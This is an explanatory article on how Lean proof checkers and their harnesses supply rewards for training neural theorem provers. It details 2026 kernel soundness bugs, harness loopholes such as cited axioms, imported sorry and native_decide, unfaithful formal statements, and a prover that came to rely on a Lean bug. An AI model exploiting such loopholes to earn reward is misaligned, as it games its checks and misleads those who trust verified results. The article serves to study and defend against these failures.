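# Imperfect Proof Verifiers and the Systems Trained on Them

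## How proof checkers supply the training signal for provers

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs. Its developers train it largely on its own attempts. The model writes many proofs, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. The verifier is usually a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language. Sometimes it is a second language model that grades proofs written in ordinary English. Both kinds of verifier accept some proofs that don't prove what the developers intended and reject some correct ones, and the prover learns from these mistakes too.

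### From source text to kernel

Most recent provers write in Lean. The following theorem fits on three lines, and apart from the names it comes from the *Tactics* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, Lean's tutorial:

```lean
theorem sandwich (p q : Prop) (x : p) (y : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro x
  exact And.intro y x
```

The top line states the theorem, which declares two propositions, p and q, and assumes that x is a proof of p and y is a proof of q. The claim after the colon is "p and q and p", which Lean reads as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The word `by` opens the proof, and the two lines under it are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of "X and Y". The `apply` line uses that rule with x as the proof of the left half, which leaves q ∧ p to prove. The `exact` line proves that from y and x.

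Lean handles this text in stages, which The Lean Language Reference describes in *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the one people type, and running the tactics is part of that translation. The elaborator also fills in whatever the author left out, such as which propositions `And.intro` is combining. Its output is a proof term. For this theorem Lean's `#print` command displays the term as

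```lean
fun p q x y => ⟨x, y, x⟩
```

where the angle brackets abbreviate the nested uses of `And.intro`. (The tutorial also proves the theorem with five tactics, and the resulting term is the same.)

The finished proof then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks it. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type (see the chapter *Propositions and Proofs* in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*). Here the pair of y and x has type q ∧ p. Pairing x with that gives a term of type p ∧ (q ∧ p), which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the last line had been `exact And.intro x y`, the elaborator would have reported an error before the kernel ran, because that term proves p ∧ q and the goal is q ∧ p.

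Lean's kernel checks proofs again after the elaborator because the elaborator is large and users extend it with their own tactics, so it is likely to contain bugs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a program of any complexity can search for a proof without adding to the code that people must trust, because its output has to be a proof in the kernel's language. A language model is one such program, so nobody needs to trust the prover, which is much of the appeal of using Lean's verdicts as a training signal. The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

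The kernel accepts axioms without proof. An axiom is a constant that someone declares to have a certain type. Lean's *Axioms* page gives an example in which one line declares an axiom of type False and a second line uses it to prove 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, since anything follows from a falsehood. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which say that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient.

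Lean also has `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that hasn't been written yet. It relies on another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. A file containing `sorry` compiles with a warning, not an error, so a file can compile even if its theorem has no proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, including those that come in through other theorems. During training, no person watches for the warning. A set of scripts called the harness sends each attempt to Lean, reads the output and records a verdict, so in practice the verifier is Lean and its harness together.

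### Training on verdicts

Expert iteration is the simpler way to use the verdicts. Developers start with a model that can already prove some theorems, sample many attempts at each theorem in a large collection, and train the model to reproduce the proofs that the verifier accepts. The basic version discards rejected attempts. Developers then repeat the process with the improved model, which should prove some theorems that the previous model missed. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes the method as training on the verified output of search, and credits it to Polu and colleagues and to Lample and colleagues.

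*Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a prover this way and adds a repair step. When a proof fails, the prover keeps revising its latest attempt until a proof is correct or the budget runs out. Successful chains of revision become training examples for repair, and problems the prover solved on the first attempt stay in the training data as examples of direct proof.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes use of the rejected attempts as well. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, and training pushes the model towards attempts that did better than expected. The algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets its idea of "expected" from a group of attempts at the same theorem. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

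Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the accepted proofs and lowers it for every token in the others. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula with 32 attempts per theorem and a clipping term that removes any further gain once a token's probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction. It gave failures a negative reward instead of the 0 used above. This does not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same numbers for any two reward values, as long as success has the higher one.

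Under this formula, a rare acceptance gets a large advantage, about 5.6 for one acceptance among 32 attempts, whether or not the verifier was right to accept the proof. When all the verdicts in a group agree, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, therefore trained only on groups with both acceptances and rejections. They also picked their training theorems in advance, keeping those that the starting model proved in one to four of eight attempts.

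*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes two Gobble-Prover models from October 2026, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then 200 steps of GRPO, with Lean 4.26 checking the proofs. The larger one started from Pythagoras-Prover-4B, and the training recipe in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) already included reinforcement learning from Lean's verdicts, so the larger model was trained on Lean's verdicts in two separate stages.

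Developers can also combine the methods. In each round, *OProver* (2026) adds newly verified proofs to the training data and uses theorems that the model proves only some of the time for reinforcement learning. Its collection holds 6.86 million proofs that passed the compiler. Nobody is going to read them all, so any proof the verifier wrongly accepted is likely to stay in the collection.

### Two error rates and one index

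Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are correct, and the verifier sorts them like this (the numbers are made up):

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 180 | 20 (wrong rejections) | 200 |
| Wrong attempts | 40 (wrong acceptances) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

A wrong acceptance, or false positive, is an attempt that the verifier accepts although it doesn't prove what the developers intended. Its rate, a, is the share of *wrong* attempts accepted, here 40/800 = 0.05. A wrong rejection, or false negative, is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects. Its rate, b, is the share of *correct* attempts rejected, here 20/200 = 0.10.

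*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of answer checking, which covers final answers to maths problems and involves no proofs. In that analysis, over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. This figure is a share of the rejections, and it is easy to confuse with b, which has a different denominator. The equivalent share in the table is 20/780, or under 3%.

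The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is a separate quantity, and it depends on how hard the problems are. In the table it is 40 out of 220, or 18%. If the theorems are harder, so that only 20 attempts in 1,000 are correct, the same verifier accepts 18 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises to 73%, though a and b haven't changed. In expert iteration, this share is the most important error measure because the accepted proofs are the training set.

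The informativeness of a verifier, J = 1 − a − b, is the acceptance rate of correct attempts minus that of wrong ones (statisticians know it as Youden's index). In the table it is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores the proof and tosses a coin has J = 0. Cai and colleagues, who write ρ₀ for a and ρ₁ for b, show where J enters the training signal. If R is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, then

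expected reward = J × R + a.

A wrong attempt earns an average reward of a and a correct one earns a + J, so the prover learns from the gap J. Cai and colleagues assume that J is positive, and their formula treats errors as random, so the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct and a model cannot learn to trigger one. Systematic errors are linked to a recognisable property of the attempt, such as a stock opening phrase that affects a model grader's verdict, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that property.

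Both rates describe how a verifier performs, whereas soundness and completeness, in the logician's sense, are properties of a logic. A sound logic proves only true statements, and a complete one proves every true statement. Lean's logic could be perfectly sound and a could still be above zero, because the kernel meant to implement that logic is a program and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, lists the soundness of the logic and its implementation in the kernel as separate assumptions, and even the strictest check it recommends depends on both.

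Incompleteness does not affect b. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. If a prover tries to prove one of these, or a false statement, every attempt fails and wastes computing time, but the rejections are right because no correct proof exists.

### One problem, from text to reward

Ji and colleagues give a small example of the whole process. The informal problem is to calculate 11⁵ − 5·11⁴ + 10·11³ − 10·11² + 5·11 − 1. By the binomial theorem, this is (11 − 1)⁵, or 100,000. The formal statement is a Lean theorem that the same sum, typed with `^` for powers and `*` for products, equals 100000.

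The task has already changed slightly, from finding the answer to confirming it. Translation can also introduce the first error, apart from any mistakes in the original problem. Lean treats bare numerals as natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The running total in this sum never falls below zero, so the statement means what it should. With the terms in another order, it might not, and the statement could then be false and impossible to prove. A person can check one such translation by eye, but for their reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues used another language model, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, to translate problems from a large public collection.

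Next the prover writes its tactics and the harness passes the file to Lean, where the elaborator and kernel process it. The checker is the second place where errors can occur. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call the kernel the "trust boundary" of this route. It certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, and everything before and after that point needs some other kind of checking. If the translation is unfaithful, the kernel can correctly accept a proof and the reward can still be wrong. That error counts towards *a* when one is measuring the whole route from problem to reward, but not when one is measuring the kernel alone.

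The harness turns Lean's output into a numerical reward. Its developers decide which warnings matter, which axioms to allow and how long to wait for a check to finish. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for instance, gives zero reward to any proof that takes more than 15 seconds to check. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group to update the model's weights.

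Some systems do not use Lean. The prover writes its proof in English and a language model grades it. This avoids errors in translating the problem into a formal statement, but no kernel checks the proof, so the reward is only as accurate as the model's grading.

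## Errors in the proof checker and its harness

A prover can be wrong in almost every attempt without doing harm, as long as the program that checks its proofs is correct. A proof assistant meets what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion if every proof, however it was produced, ends up in a form that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the Automath proof-checking project in the 1960s.

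A small kernel is easier to check because people can read it line by line, and someone else can rewrite it in another programming language and compare the verdicts. Nobody can do that with a large library of tactics, let alone with the weights of a language model. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than that of Rocq (then called Coq), where people had occasionally found soundness bugs. For years the plan seemed to work, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history.

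But a working kernel contains more than the rules of the logic. To check large proofs in a reasonable time, Lean's kernel also has fast arithmetic for big numbers, a cache of earlier answers and a memory manager. It also needs intricate bookkeeping for complicated definitions. Several of the bugs people found in 2026 were in this kind of code.

### One proof of False proves everything

In Lean, `False` is a proposition that has no proof. If someone does obtain a proof of it, any other proposition follows in one line:

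```lean
theorem anything (p : Prop) (h : False) : p := False.elim h
```

`False.elim` is a proof by cases. To prove p from h, a proof of `False`, one considers every way h could have been constructed. There are none, so nothing remains to prove. In ordinary reasoning, too, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose it is raining and not raining. Since it is raining, the statement "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is true. Since it is also not raining, the moon must be made of cheese.

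`False.elim` proves any statement from a proof of `False`. Mathematicians use this step all the time, when a case in a proof contradicts its own assumptions. But if a bug lets someone prove `False` with no assumptions, a prover could start every attempt with that same proof and finish with `False.elim`, regardless of the theorem.

This makes a soundness bug a systematic error, so the kernel's wrong-acceptance rate a depends on the prover. It is practically zero for a prover that has never found the bug and 1 for one that pastes the block into every attempt. In the second case, J = 1 − a − b is zero even if the kernel never rejects a correct proof, and the reward no longer depends on whether the mathematics is right.

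### The soundness bugs of 2026

Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few bugs that mattered for soundness. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them.

In March, a search using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. It produced none in Lean's official kernel, though it found faults in independent kernels for Lean. The two systems had unequal help from experts, so this difference was weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sounder. That evidence looks even weaker now that Lean's developers have fixed at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it, in releases between 22 July and 21 August.

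Most of these bugs involve metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean compiles a file. Tactics are metaprograms, and users can write their own. A harness that compiles a prover's file therefore also runs any metaprograms the prover put in it.

Patrick Hulin found issue #14484 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which exports the proof to text before checking it.

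The next bug got much more attention because it allowed a "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. Any statement follows from False, so the bug could have been used to prove the conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

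In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced the fault to nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. That definition is nested because the new type appears inside another type, the list. To handle it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type in place of "list of trees". If a type takes a parameter that its members never use, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel therefore did not check what the user had supplied for the parameter, and Kumar's file contained something ill-typed there.

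Ordinary Lean code can't trigger this bug, since Lean's front end checks those arguments before they reach the kernel. Triggering it takes a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura correctly calls it a bug in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's theory, but the distinction hardly matters for a harness. The proof of False used no `sorry` and no axioms, and it worked even through comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The security company VulnCheck added the bug to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its entry, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), gives the bug a severity of 6.8 out of 10 and lists building someone else's project and importing a malicious dependency among the ways to fall victim to it.

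More fixes followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists kernel changes and marks which ones were soundness bugs and which of those also affected users of comparator. One bug besides the Collatz bug has both marks. It involved expressions that could simplify to `Prop`, the type of all propositions.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, describes the fixes.

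One of the three errors was in a cache. While checking a proof, the kernel repeatedly tests whether two expressions are equal by computation. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. The kernel stored the positive results in a structure that merges groups. If x equals y and y equals z, all three end up in one group, and the kernel then treats x and z as equal, even though it might have rejected that pair if it had compared them first. Each positive result was correct, but the result of a comparison now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. A crafted definition exploited this to make the kernel generate an induction rule whose type disagreed with how the rule computes, which made it possible to prove False. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits.

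Another of Selsam's bugs was in the test for whether something is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop users from reading data out of a proof. If they could read 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, 0 would equal 1. When the kernel couldn't simplify a type far enough to decide whether it was a proposition, it returned "not a proposition" instead of raising an error, which disabled this protection.

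Selsam's remaining bug was in Lean's memory management, so studying Lean's type theory would not have revealed it. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, get Lean to free an object that was still in use, and exploit that error to produce a proof of False.

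According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three need a deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, but not to someone compiling their own work. A prover in training is an untrusted source, but nobody seems to have caught one constructing such an input on its own initiative. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. I don't find this very reassuring, because a model trained with reinforcement learning can exploit a bug without intending to cheat. Nobody asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to exploit a bug, for example, but it produced proofs that relied on a Lean bug involving the `apply?` tactic.

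### What a second kernel buys

People usually guard against errors in one proof checker by checking the proof again with another. The best-known independent kernel for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean and is part of a long project to prove a Lean kernel correct.

An attacker can get one proof past several independent kernels by exploiting a different bug in each. Kumar's Collatz file did this with the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did inspect the place that the official kernel skipped, but the old version failed to check a type name in projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. The file put an expression in that place that the old nanoda misjudged, so both kernels accepted it. This contradicts de Moura's argument in March that independent kernels give strong protection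 because an attacker would have to get past all of them with the same bug.

Fooling both kernels is still difficult, since two bugs are only useful together if both can be exploited at the same point in a proof. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as people keep both kernels up to date. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. If it had, then public bug reports for one kernel can be used to attack anyone who hasn't upgraded.

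August supplied a case closer to what de Moura had in mind in March. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof based on the faulty test for propositions, so here a single proof beat two separately written kernels with no need for a second trick. The release notes and the postmortem by de Moura give these results for the Collatz bug and Selsam's three:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
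|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (Collatz) | Does not have the bug | Has the bug |
| Cache that depends on the order of questions | Catches both exploits | No result given |
| Faulty test for propositions | Accepts the bogus proof | Developers believe it lacks the bug |
| Overflow of the reference counter | Unaffected | No result given |

Lean4lean shares the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. It also runs on Lean's own runtime, so it is a poor safeguard against faults in that runtime. Nanoda would have stopped three of the four bugs, and lean4lean looks useful against the fourth. Four bugs are too few to estimate how often kernels fail together, but they do show that how a kernel was written affects which bugs it shares with others.

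The same caution applies to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a common set of test proofs. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December 2026. The Arena makes it easier to notice when one checker disagrees with the rest, and bugs often appear as such disagreements. But 36 checkers do not provide 36 independent checks if some are ports of others, or if their developers all misread the same rule.

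A little arithmetic shows what a harness gains by accepting only proofs that two kernels both accept. If their errors were random and independent, the rates would combine as

a = a₁ × a₂ and b = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂).

If two kernels each accept 1% of wrong proofs and reject 2% of correct ones (made-up rates, far worse than any real kernel's), and their errors are independent, then requiring both to accept a proof lets through 0.01% of wrong proofs and rejects 3.96% of correct ones. Wrong acceptances fall by a factor of a hundred and wrong rejections nearly double, which is a good trade-off for accidental errors. The calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, where somebody searches for a proof that gets past both kernels.

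The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The proof, which Breitner describes as AI-written, has 17 million lines, so confidence in it depended on the checkers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers had accepted it, including con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

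Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof filled 61.6 GB when exported to text. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, though five ran out of steps at the default setting and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer con-leche accepted it. A harness that did not separate step-limit failures and missing verdicts from rejections would have recorded a correct proof as rejected.

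Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which contained the fixes for Selsam's three bugs. All the checkers could still share a fault, but it would have to be present in several codebases written in different languages and be missed by con-leche's correctness proof. This is much safer than in July, when the official kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda could both accept a disproof of Collatz.

Running more kernels has also become easier. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. A training harness can run the extra kernels only on proofs that the official kernel has accepted, which are a small share of all attempts when the theorems are hard.

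### Loopholes outside the kernel

These bugs all took skill to find, but a prover can get a bad proof accepted with much less effort if the harness doesn't check what the proof assumes.

The simplest way to get an unproved theorem accepted is to declare it as an axiom and then cite it. A harness can prevent this by rejecting any proof whose `#print axioms` output lists anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

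`sorry` is almost as easy to catch, but it can be in an imported file. If a benchmark stores each target theorem in a file with `sorry` as its proof, and the prover's attempt can import that file, the attempt can prove the theorem in one line by citing it. A harness that searches the attempt's text for `sorry` won't find it, and Lean issued its warning earlier, when it compiled the imported file. Half-finished lemmas in a project have the same effect. In both cases, the axiom listing still shows `sorryAx`.

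The tactic `native_decide` is harder to judge because honest authors use it too. It proves statements that a computation can settle, such as that a particular large number is prime. The related tactic `decide` has the kernel do the computation from the logical definitions, which can be very slow. `native_decide` instead compiles the definitions to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which are far larger than the kernel. It also depends on any instruction in the file that tells the compiler to run different code in place of a definition, and a prover can write such an instruction.

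Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that a single fault in Lean's function for extracting part of a string was enough to produce a fake proof of the theorem. The security firm found the fault while working with GPT-5.6. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty, while `native_decide` proves that it isn't. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was not a kernel bug, and the fake proof can be detected by a fourth entry in its axiom listing.

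`native_decide` can appear in that listing under different names. In Lean files from January 2026, it appears as `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. In the later Trail of Bits example, it appears as an axiom whose name starts with the theorem's name. A harness using a list of forbidden axioms drawn up in January would have accepted the later proof, while one that allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proofs in both cases.

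Even a clean axiom listing can mislead if the prover's code has run in the checker's process. In January 2026, James Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* presented a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem with a single axiom in its listing, a standard one. The file built a corrupted object in memory, which Lean treated as a natural number, and passed it to the kernel inside a definition. The kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory results about the object's size. Two checking tools accepted the proof: lean4checker, which runs compiled files through the kernel again, and SafeVerify, which compares a submission with the theorem it is supposed to prove. Both read Lean's compiled files, which preserved the corruption. Comparator rejected the proof because it first wrote the proof out as text, which turned the object into an ordinary number.

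In the discussion, SafeVerify's developer argued that a kernel with built-in arithmetic ought to handle bad numbers safely. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, disagreed and said the problem wasn't specific to numbers. The kernel assumes that every object it receives was properly built, and he thought it hopeless to guard each step against objects that weren't. He suspected that Rocq's kernel had the same weakness. SafeVerify had a fix for Hanson's file within six hours, but Böving thought similar attacks were almost certainly possible against any tool that loads compiled files from an untrusted author. The reference-counter bug in August partly supports his view, since it also arose from memory handling rather than logic.

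Another participant asked why anyone except AI companies should care, since most people who write Lean aren't trying to fool it. AI companies are the relevant case here, because a training harness runs code written by a model that is rewarded whenever its proof is accepted. This happens millions of times without anybody watching.

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny compiled seven tiny files with Lean 4.34.1, one honest and six deceptive, to show which checks catch which tricks. Lean reported a successful build for all seven. The axiom listing exposed two of the deceptive files. A third had skipped the kernel, and only running its compiled output through a kernel afterwards revealed this. The other three passed every automatic check, including nanoda, because their proofs were valid. Their definitions had been changed, so that a line that looks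 like 2 + 2 = 5 states something else that is true. The author's standing matters little here, because anyone can rerun files this small.

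## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Sonny's last three deceptive files passed because someone had deliberately changed a definition. The same thing happens by accident when someone makes a small mistake translating a problem into Lean. The kernel checks the proof against the statement in the file, not against the original problem.

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the original problem. No proof assistant can test this, because the original is in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to compare the two. Training a prover takes far more theorems than people have formalised by hand, so developers have language models translate problems in bulk, and people read few of the translations.

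### How a translation changes the meaning

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, sets it to 0, along with the square root of any negative real number. Subtraction of natural numbers similarly stops at zero. People who know these conventions work around them, often by adding a hypothesis such as b ≤ a, but Lean gives no error message if a translator forgets the hypothesis.

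Here is a theorem that is false on paper and true in Lean:

```lean
theorem gap (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a - b = 0 := by
  omega
```

A Lean theorem might state that `a - b = 0` for natural numbers (ℕ) with `a ≤ b`. Read as ordinary mathematics, this means that a and b are equal whenever a is at most b. In Lean, it means only that subtraction stops at zero, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, proves it at once. The theorem would be false for integers (ℤ).

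The convention can also make a true theorem false. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, has one about two sets of numbers. M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so it starts 2, 5, 10, 17. N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The problem asks how the sets are related, and the answer is that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which changes the first few members of N:

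| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

On paper, N is the set 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and it contains M. The Lean version of N omits 1 and 2, so M contains N instead. The formal statement is false, and a prover will earn no reward however many times it tries to prove it.

Contradictory hypotheses cause a different problem:

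```lean
theorem vacuous (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : x = 1000 := by
  omega
```

No integer is both negative and positive, so no x satisfies the hypotheses and the theorem is vacuously true. The tactic finds the contradiction and never uses the number 1000, so the same proof would work for any other conclusion. This is the `False.elim` step again, but here the kernel is right to accept it. Unlike a soundness bug, which can be used to prove any theorem, this contradiction only helps prove this one.

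In real benchmarks the contradiction is harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word in the letters a and b, where N is the minimal period, the shortest shift that leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version assumed that no natural number below N is a period. But zero is a natural number, and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies that hypothesis, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines without using any combinatorics. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement, which only needed to exclude zero.

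Translations can also leave out parts of a problem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and then asks when equality occurs. One widely used Lean version keeps only the inequality. Another problem defines an operation a \* b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 \* 6. One version states the theorem as 2⁶ + 6² = 100, so the prover only has to do the arithmetic and doesn't have to apply the definition.

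Even experts can misjudge whether an omitted hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list an algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the hypothesis that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They call that hypothesis essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean has. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

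### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for such faults and ran them on five well-known benchmarks. For subtraction, the program finds each a − b in the natural numbers and tries to prove from the hypotheses that b ≤ a. If it fails, it issues a warning. Other programs look for unguarded division, for values that make the theorem false and for hypotheses that contradict each other. Grouped by benchmark, the results are:

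| Benchmark | Variants | Entries | Warnings | Certified by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The audit counts each fork and subset separately, so its totals can include the same problem several times. Two of the seven miniF2F variants contain the same formal statements, split differently into training and test sets, and each adds the same 74 warnings. One statement can also trigger several warnings, which is why ProverBench has more warnings than problems.

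A warning may be a false alarm, because the program can miss a hypothesis that makes the subtraction safe. The auditors checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real. The 398 certified defects are more reliable, but half of them are unrelated to translation. These 199 are findings of axioms in ProverBench's problem files, which a prover could cite as loopholes like those a harness should already block. The other 199 defects amount to just under 2% of the entries.

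The share of formal statements that a machine has shown to be false or vacuous is probably well below the true share of unfaithful statements. A machine can prove falsity or vacuity from the Lean text alone, but it can't prove that a true statement omits part of the original question, because the omitted part appears only in the English.

To see how the defects affect scores, the auditors took 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B. Neither solved any of the originals, which were all unprovable. Of the corrected problems, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. These are small models from 2025. A current prover would presumably solve more of the corrected problems, but it still could not solve any of the originals. Unprovable problems therefore account for a larger share of failures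 as provers improve. If 10 of 500 problems are unprovable, a perfect prover scores 98%.

Weakened statements raise scores instead, because a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove. The provers that the auditors tried did worse on the human-corrected version of ProofNet than on the original. Since one benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, its score may look about right only because their effects partly cancel. The effects don't cancel for individual problems, and training gives rewards problem by problem.

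### Can a model judge faithfulness?

One remedy is to ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with known labels, asking yes-or-no questions about six kinds of error for each, 552 questions in all. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on, caught 91% of the errors (recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 87% and a precision of 30%.

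The reported accuracy of 54.6% implies that GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm on roughly half of the questions where the correct answer was no. Treated as a verifier of translations, it has a of about 0.09 and b of about 0.52, so J is about 0.4. That makes it a poor filter for a benchmark of 100 problems, where every lost problem matters. It could still be useful for a training set of a million statements if the developers can accept losing half of the good ones. The discarded half won't be random, though. A judge that tends to flag unfamiliar definitions would remove the more advanced mathematics first.

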